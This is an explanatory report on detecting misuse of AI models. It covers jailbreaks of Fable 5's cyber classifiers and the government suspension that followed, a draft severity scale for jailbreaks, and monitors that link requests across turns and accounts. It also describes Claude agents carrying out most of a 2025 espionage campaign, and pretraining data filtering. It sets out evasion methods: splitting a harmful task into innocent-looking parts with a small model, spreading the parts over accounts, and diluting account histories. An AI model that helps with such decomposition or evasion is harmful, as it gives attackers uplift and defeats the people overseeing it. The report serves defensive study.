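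The main reply is that attackers would be among those who gained full access if it were open to everyone, while withholding it entirely would leave defenders with weaker tools. Anthropic can also point out that people don't need approval to use its general models to review code, find vulnerabilities in their own source code and fix known problems. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards can apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic now says includes Mythos 5.2.

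Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. The fund could protect people who would never qualify for access themselves, because they may use the repaired software, but it doesn't help unverified researchers whose work is blocked.

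Approving more applicants would exclude fewer harmless users, but it would also make verification less informative. If a developer approved nearly everyone who applied, harmful users would be almost as common among verified users as among the public, and approval would no longer justify answering a request that the developer would otherwise block. Offering several levels of access eases this problem because the developer can require less evidence where the help is less dangerous. Some harmless people would still have a lower level of access than their work requires.

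## Why do harmful requests get through?

Three days after Claude Fable 5 launched with an unusually wide safety margin, the US government restricted it because researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The harmful requests that defenders report missing get through for four main reasons: a harmful purpose can look like ordinary research, the harm may show only when a detector reads the request and response together, an input may be unlike anything in the training data, and attackers adjust to whatever a system blocks.

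### A harmful purpose that looks like research

An attacker can describe a break-in as a security test, or a poison as a toxicology problem. A professional might send the same text, as with the file-sharing request. Less convincing disguises also work quite often, as Google DeepMind found when it tested its Gemini probes on reworded attack requests.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the riskiest security work, including exploit writing and penetration testing, whatever reason the user gives. Anthropic said in July 2026 that this would continue until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It has since opened some of this work to verified professionals.

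Attackers also need help with many tasks that look harmless enough to allow. In an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that had used AI for cyberattack work, 560 (67.3%) had used it to prepare, for example by writing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Fable 5 should always block malware, but code for an attack can look ordinary until its purpose becomes clear, because legitimate backup programs also copy and encrypt files.

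### Harm that neither half shows alone

An input classifier can miss a vague request that leads to a dangerous answer, and an output classifier can miss an answer such as "the second address", which is dangerous only if the user asked where to find somebody they want to hurt. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together, solved much of this problem, but red-teamers still found one jailbreak that worked on all their target questions.

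An exchange classifier can't use information from outside the conversation, such as what the same person asked from another account, so harmful tasks split over many separate requests need a different kind of monitoring.

### Inputs the training data didn't cover

Detectors do worse on unfamiliar languages, formats and lengths, as Llama Guard did in Igbo and simple probes did on very long texts. Developers usually respond by adding the missing kind of input to the training data. This works well for gaps they know about, but there are far more ways to phrase a request than any training set can include.

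Guardrails may also have a mathematical limit. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

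This result matters only for detectors that let useful work through, since a detector that blocked every request would miss nothing. It also does not show how long an attacker would need to find a gap, or how much harm the gap would allow. A gap that takes a skilled team a year to find is a much smaller problem than one that a beginner finds in an afternoon.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can use each block to adjust their next attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated method had defeated two leading deployed classifiers. It recommended monitoring across many interactions.

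Developers try to adapt faster than attackers. Besides its real-time classifiers, Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan included offline monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, intelligence on known attackers, and quick fixes. After the events of June 2026, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and began building a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

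A developer can fix only the gaps it finds or hears about, and serious attackers have good reason not to report the ones they use. The attackers who get help from models may also be becoming more dangerous. In Anthropic's study of 832 accounts, the share that the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The study could include only accounts that Anthropic had noticed, so some of the rise may reflect better detection of skilled attackers.

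Public claims of a jailbreak need checking too. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have broken its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that persuading a model to drop its own refusals doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic is right about the classifiers, but the assessment of these answers was its own.

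### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for vetted partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the date several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to provide security information that it should have withheld, and Amazon called administration officials about their report on Thursday night. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It isn't clear whether Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

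On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By Anthropic's account, it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent it an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

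Nolan says this was the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

#### The government's reasons

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". He also argued that Anthropic could hardly call a bypass of its guardrails minor when it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

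Officials told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that a prompt fix or a pause would have prevented the order, and that Anthropic had been overconfident.

Another reason may have been that, according to Semafor, the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which might let the group copy the model's abilities. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak.

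Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed other departments had not reviewed it, and said the law didn't require them to.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that the requests were ordinary code review. Its later tests supported part of this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

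Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the researchers had used publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and that the report discussed no new flaws in real software. She thinks that defenders need to use AI this way, and that a model that couldn't do it would also be worse at finding bugs and testing repairs.

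Anthropic also objected to the order's implied standard that one narrow bypass justifies a recall. It said this standard would stop nearly all new releases, because it doesn't think any developer can currently prevent every jailbreak.

#### What the evidence could settle

Anthropic seems to have been judging what the technique had produced, while officials were worried about what the underlying model could do if the technique went further. Showing that weaker models could do the tasks in the report answers the claim that those outputs were dangerous, but it doesn't show how the technique would have performed on harder targets. Flaws that Haiku can exploit are too easy to reveal any advantage that Fable 5 has.

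The blogger thezvi proposed a better test in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Testers who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit the software, some using Fable 5 with the reported technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the bypass gave no uplift on that target. The government would have learned much more from a few such trials than from either the original report or Anthropic's comparison.

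The order also made outside testing harder. As thezvi pointed out, it shut out the UK AI Security Institute, one of the main groups that had been looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards.

#### The return

On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that this exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

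By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the rest yield too little detail to help an attacker. The change also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

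A 99% block rate offers less protection against somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, though repeated blocks would probably draw attention to the account well before that. The larger limitation is that the rate is measured on one known technique, so it is a poor guide to how often a new one would be blocked.

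### Four categories of cybersecurity request

The Amazon report revealed a miss only if it described something the classifiers should have blocked. The day after the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed list that sorts requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, data theft, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
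| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, taking malware apart, investigating an attack | Allow |

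Setting the boundaries involves judgement. For example, defenders regularly practise hiding from security software, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because real attackers do it so often and the potential harm is high. Anthropic has also moved the boundaries since July. With Fable 5.1, for instance, it began allowing everybody to search for flaws in source code.

Some harmful requests fall outside all four categories. The cyber classifiers don't cover theft from cryptocurrency wallets or fraud that involves no malware. If a cyber classifier lets such a request through, it has applied its policy correctly, and blocking the request depends on other safeguards. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these subjects.

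Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the low-risk group, since other models could find the same flaws. Anthropic therefore calls the bypass minor, meaning it reached only into the safety margin. The exploit demonstration fits this description less well, because writing exploits is on the high-risk list and the classifiers should have blocked it. But Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, so the demonstration gave an attacker almost nothing new.

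### Rating how bad a miss is

AI companies have no common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, as software companies do for security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in July 2026 and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

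- Capability gain is another name for uplift. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that speeds up experts a great deal, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
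- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, scores 0.

If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

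#### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, the flaw in logging software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak takes one prompt and works on no other flaw, and its discoverer has told only the developer.

A prompt that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain. It would also have scored high on ease of weaponisation, because one prompt is enough. It would have scored 0 on breadth because it works on only one flaw, and 0 on discoverability because it was secret. Reviewers could then have raised the level above the one given by the total, since the draft lists a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so. If the discoverer had posted the prompt online, the discoverability score would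 have been higher.

Today the capability gain is 0, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 even if the prompt is public and anybody can use it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the same shift for capabilities in general, where what counts as advanced today may become routine defensive practice.

#### Problems with the scale

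Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. If all four axes ran from 0 to 4, a public, one-prompt technique that worked on everything but gave a capability gain of only 1 would total 13. A secret and difficult technique for finding one flaw that no expert could find would total 4. Reviewers could raise the difficult technique's rating, but they couldn't lower the public one's. Perhaps the public technique should keep its high rating, because a small advantage for thousands of attackers can do a lot of damage, but the draft decides this only by adding the scores.

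Each time a company releases a stronger model, the "widely available" alternatives that serve as the baseline improve, so the same jailbreak of a rival's model becomes less severe. This is the right way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but if every developer reasons this way, the help available to attackers can keep growing while each miss still gets a low rating.

Resilient Cyber suggests that jailbreak scores could fail in a similar way to CVSS scores, which rate the severity of software flaws. A CVSS score doesn't account for whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does, and research found that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than picking at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. None of the four axes for scoring jailbreaks measures what the targeted model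 can do, although the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot.

Even so, the severity of a miss is a better basis for deciding whether to withdraw a model than the fact that one occurred, because every large deployment will have misses. Developers still need to count misses, because a detector that often fails on minor requests may also be failing on serious ones that nobody has reported. A severity rating is also only as good as the tests behind it, and in June nobody had shown how far the technique could go.

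### Who should decide?

The developer knows its model best and can repair a classifier within days. But it loses money whenever the model is offline, so it has a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale run by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its writer is a founding member of OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities and admits to being biased, but the argument doesn't depend on OWASP being the right choice.

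A government can weigh secret intelligence and has no product to protect. But the June order shows the weakness of deciding by private letter, since Anthropic had to answer a concern that the letter didn't specify. Two weeks later, the think tank CNAS (2026) said the severity of the bypass was still in dispute.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Export law covers the "release" of a technology, but somebody who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's parameters or code. The government could reply that users can train a rival model on enough of those answers, but the essay finds that comparable rules for software don't favour this argument.

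Anthropic doesn't dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a process set out in law, with technical grounds that the developer can examine. Kessler expects more rules on model releases but told Congress that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more security. He pointed to a presidential order of June 2026 under which, for now, developers may voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before release.

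It would be reasonable for the developer to start repairs at once, for independent testers to measure the uplift, and for the government to restrict a model only under published criteria, with a faster process for emergencies. The testers would need to include people who defend real systems. Moussouris, who has advised the government on export controls, thinks the government misread Amazon's report because too few of its advisers understood how much defensive security work looks like an attack.

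## Can monitoring recognise intent across many requests?

The detectors described so far examine one request or conversation at a time, so they can miss a harmful project split into ordinary-looking tasks. Suppose a prohibited project has five steps, each of which is also part of many harmless jobs. If 1 in 100 harmless users asks for help with each step in a given month, a request for one step is very weak evidence of misuse. But if the steps were unrelated, only 1 harmless user in 10 billion would ask for help with all five in the same month.

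In practice the steps are related, because some professions involve all of them. The combination is therefore stronger evidence than any single step, but much weaker than it would be if the steps were independent.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example. People applying for remote jobs under false identities had language models draft cover letters and answer interview questions, which honest applicants also ask models to do.

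### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can combine weak clues by adding log-likelihood ratios. For a clue *x*, the ratio compares how often it appears in the requests of harmful and harmless users:

LLR(*x*) = ln( P(*x* | harmful user) / P(*x* | harmless user) )

The monitor starts with the log-odds that a user is harmful and adds the LLR of each new request. Suppose one user in 10,000 is harmful, so the starting value is ln(1/9,999) = −9.21. Suppose also that 40% of a harmful user's requests touch on a sensitive subject, compared with 20% of a typical harmless user's. A request on that subject adds ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, and any other request adds ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. The table shows the result after 100 requests.

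| User | Sensitive requests | Change in score | Final log-odds | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful user | 40 | +10.5 | 1.3 | 78% |
| Typical harmless user | 20 | −9.2 | −18.4 | about 1 in 90 million |
| Harmless security professional | 40 | +10.5 | 1.3 | 78% |

No single request moved the score by more than 0.69, yet the total separates the first two users very well. The total fails on the security professional, who asks about the subject as often as an attacker does. With these numbers, the score will drift upward for anyone who devotes more than about 29% of their requests to the subject. A longer history makes the error worse, and after 200 requests the monitor would assign a probability close to 1 that the professional is harmful.

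A badly designed monitor can also raise a typical harmless user's score over time. If it added points for sensitive requests but subtracted none for the others, 20 sensitive requests out of 100 would bring the estimate to 99%. Counting related requests as separate evidence has a similar effect, because ten follow-up questions about one project add little information beyond the first.

Subtracting points for harmless requests makes an attacker look more like a typical user if they also use the account for a lot of unrelated work.

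Monitors can use better clues than the subject of a request. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes keeping a running score for each conversation, based on how far its meaning has drifted, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model has gradually become more compliant.

### Keeping a record of one account

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested how well a provider could catch tasks split across many requests by keeping a record of each user's requests. To find questions on which a strong model would give an attacker real uplift, they filtered 4,800 generated candidates down to 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without safety training could answer.

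A small open-weight model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, put these to a stronger model and assembled the answers. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, 50.6% of the answers were correct, up from 1.3% when GPT-5 was asked the questions directly. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing probably accounts for some of the increase.

Llama Guard 3, judging one prompt at a time, could barely distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of biology questions that models normally answer (AUC 0.60). Training it on examples of both raised the AUC to 0.76.

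The team then simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. Keeping only the latest requests failed when harmless ones had pushed out the important ones, so the team kept the 30 with the highest harm scores and had a language model judge them together. This raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard. Much of the benefit seems to depend on the judge's ability to work out how the requests fit together.

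False positives still rose considerably when harmful users mixed in many harmless requests. Keeping the highest scores also creates the same problem as taking a probe's maximum score over a long text. If 5% of a harmless user's requests look suspicious, a history of ten requests will contain 0.5 suspicious requests on average, while a history of 400 will contain 20, enough to fill two-thirds of the record.

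Giving the judge the entire history may not help. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared a judge that read each session separately, one that read every session in order, and one that read only the 50 most telling fragments. On attacks that a model had reworded to look innocent within each session, the first two lost about half their recall, while the third kept its recall. The full history fitted easily into the judge's input, so the harmless material seems to have obscured the attack. Each test set had 54 scenarios and all the judges were Claude models, so the result is more useful as a guide to design than as an estimate of accuracy.

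A monitor also has to raise its flag in time. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 records of agents at work. In the harmful ones, they marked the period from when the agent first commits to something harmful until the attacker's goal is complete. In one record, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those points counts as timely, whereas a flag at message 1 would have no basis and one at message 71 would come after the data was sent.

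On split tasks, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95, but none of the 17 monitor set-ups was good at placing its first flag inside the marked period, which typically lasted ten messages. A monitor can therefore score highly at recognising attacks that it would interrupt too early or too late. A language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so timing could differ in real use.

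### Linking several accounts

An attacker with several accounts can give each one a small part of the task. In the example above, a harmful user's 100 requests added 10.5 to the score. If that user spread them evenly over five accounts, each account's score would rise by only 2.1, and the monitor would estimate each account's probability of harm at about 0.08%.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that tries to put these pieces back together. It works on live traffic as follows:

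1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A separate model turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system uses these numbers to find the most similar group of earlier requests from any account, or starts a new group if nothing is close enough.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests and drops duplicates.
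4. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the highest scores in its group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to allow the new one.

Comparing a request with a summary of each group takes far less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests never reach the language model used in the last step, so most users notice almost no delay.

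The team tested the system by hiding cyberattacks in simulated traffic, with the attacks split across accounts. The table compares the system with a standard monitor that read each conversation separately. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
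| 10 | Linked | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Linked | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, lower threshold | Linked | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, lower threshold | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Linking accounts clearly helped, and the monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier. But its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real attacks are much rarer than one conversation in 100. Even at the lowest false positive rate in the table, the monitor would refuse something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. That is too many for automatic blocking on a public service, though a provider could use the same signal to choose cases for review.

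Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, knowing fully how each one worked. They found that differences in vocabulary could scatter one attack over several groups, so the team changed the system to check a set of related groups. The exercise also showed that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing one tend to try variations from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the pieces can still complete part of a task.

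### Investigating accounts after the fact

Providers also look for patterns offline, after the model has answered. Because no user is waiting for a reply, providers can use slower models and human investigators, but some of the harm may already have happened. The UK AI Security Institute recommended monitoring across many interactions, and offline review is one way to do it.

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. This can reveal an automated influence campaign whose separate posts look harmless. The company's investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and follow hacker forums and social media.

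The usual response to serious misuse is a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts from July to December 2025. That total includes every kind of violation, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, so it doesn't show how many users were dangerous.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, partly to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but the charges deter only people who pay their own bills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic also doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks.

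### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

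The attackers' software divided the operation into tasks such as scanning a system or checking a password, and gave these to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests.

Anthropic eventually detected the campaign through its sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic doesn't say when the attackers started, so the delay before detection is unknown, but they had already launched the campaign by then. In response, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and worked on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

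### Five biology cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In the first case, a single blocked request was enough to start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier immediately blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application named a military research institute, which made reviewers more concerned. They found a platform that was already giving dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

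The operator was back within days of the bans, and the platform began using more permissive models from other companies for biology prompts that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit material that described the same research's changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain.

The second case took longer to find. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block such work, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says these weaker models gave mostly clerical help, which limited the uplift before it found the account.

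The third case shows why tracking an account is a poor way to track a person. A reseller used one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A running score for the account would have mixed this customer's requests with everyone else's. The application focused on weakening the virus, so the classifiers didn't block it.

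The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. The classifiers let most of the work through by design, because it could equally lead to new medicines. Anthropic banned those users for hiding their location. It concluded that a classifier can't both allow and prevent such research, and that the strongest biology capabilities belong in verified access programmes.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A monitor that flagged misuse based on the institution alone would therefore usually be wrong.

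### Evidence that one provider doesn't have

A provider can combine evidence only from the requests it receives. The chikungunya platform also used other companies' models, so no single company had a full record of the work. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected laboratories, which helps if they act quickly, but sharing findings after an investigation is much slower than combining scores during an attack.

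Open-weight models leave even less evidence, because a person can run one on their own computer. In the tests by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, the small model split the task and assembled the answers, so the company running the stronger model received only the innocent-looking parts and never saw the full goal.

In a case from Mali, Anthropic found that one subscriber had used Claude to design and build a national surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the subscriber ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the system already in use.

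Linking accounts by shared internet addresses or payment details can recover some missing evidence. Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it connected to two units working for Iranian security agencies. But colleagues in one office also share an internet address, and combining their requests could make a team's harmless work look like a coordinated attack.

### The privacy cost

To connect requests over several days, a provider has to store them. This conflicts with zero data retention, under which a provider discards prompts and responses after checking them. Many businesses had negotiated such terms before Anthropic introduced 30-day storage for its Mythos-class models in June 2026. Forrester told clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that using one of these models overrode their agreement for that traffic and that they could not opt out.

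Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as trying hundreds of small variations of a prompt, become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage. If an attacker spread a project over several months, much of the record could therefore be deleted before the project ended.

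Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they would have to tell their customers that another company held sensitive data, and might have to change contracts. Some also work under rules about who may read legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers might not be allowed to see these.

In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise that the company had worked out with more than 100 businesses. Customers can keep the stored activity in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

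The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy the month before. Ordinary subscribers don't get this choice. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to them and that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

The new arrangement also moves work to the customer, which has to find staff to review the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Having the customer review alerts makes sense when the threat is a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because the company wants to stop the misuse and knows what its staff should be doing.

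It works much less well if the customer is the attacker, who would then receive the warnings. This is a realistic concern because the chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide its content. How well the monitoring works therefore depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic chooses eligible customers. The parts of an attack spread over several companies may also be harder to link if each company's records stay in a separate cloud.

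Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Its classifiers can still check each of those exchanges, but Anthropic has no stored history to search for patterns.

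## Can detection replace removing the dangerous capability?

Misuse detection works only where the developer controls access to the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals the weights (the parameters) of a hosted one, can run it without the developer's classifiers, and the developer never receives the requests. Removing the dangerous capability would still help in these cases, because the model could not do the task.

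Developers can try to remove a dangerous capability before, during or after training. They can filter dangerous text out of the training data, train the model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in parts they can delete, or try to erase the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that is relevant to weapons. Their filter was a cascade:

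1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology.
2. Software searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents passed.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those that scored above a threshold.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the third step and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

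The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which the model had to rate each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

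An attacker who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 305 million tokens of sensitive biology text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing protections that developers add after training. One such protection, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

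The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training set, so a determined attacker could do much more training. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to write.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a new model on the rest. It scored 30.8% on hazardous multiple-choice questions, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The team found no significant loss in general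 knowledge, coding or prose. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it's hard to predict how much filtering would lower the score of a much stronger model.

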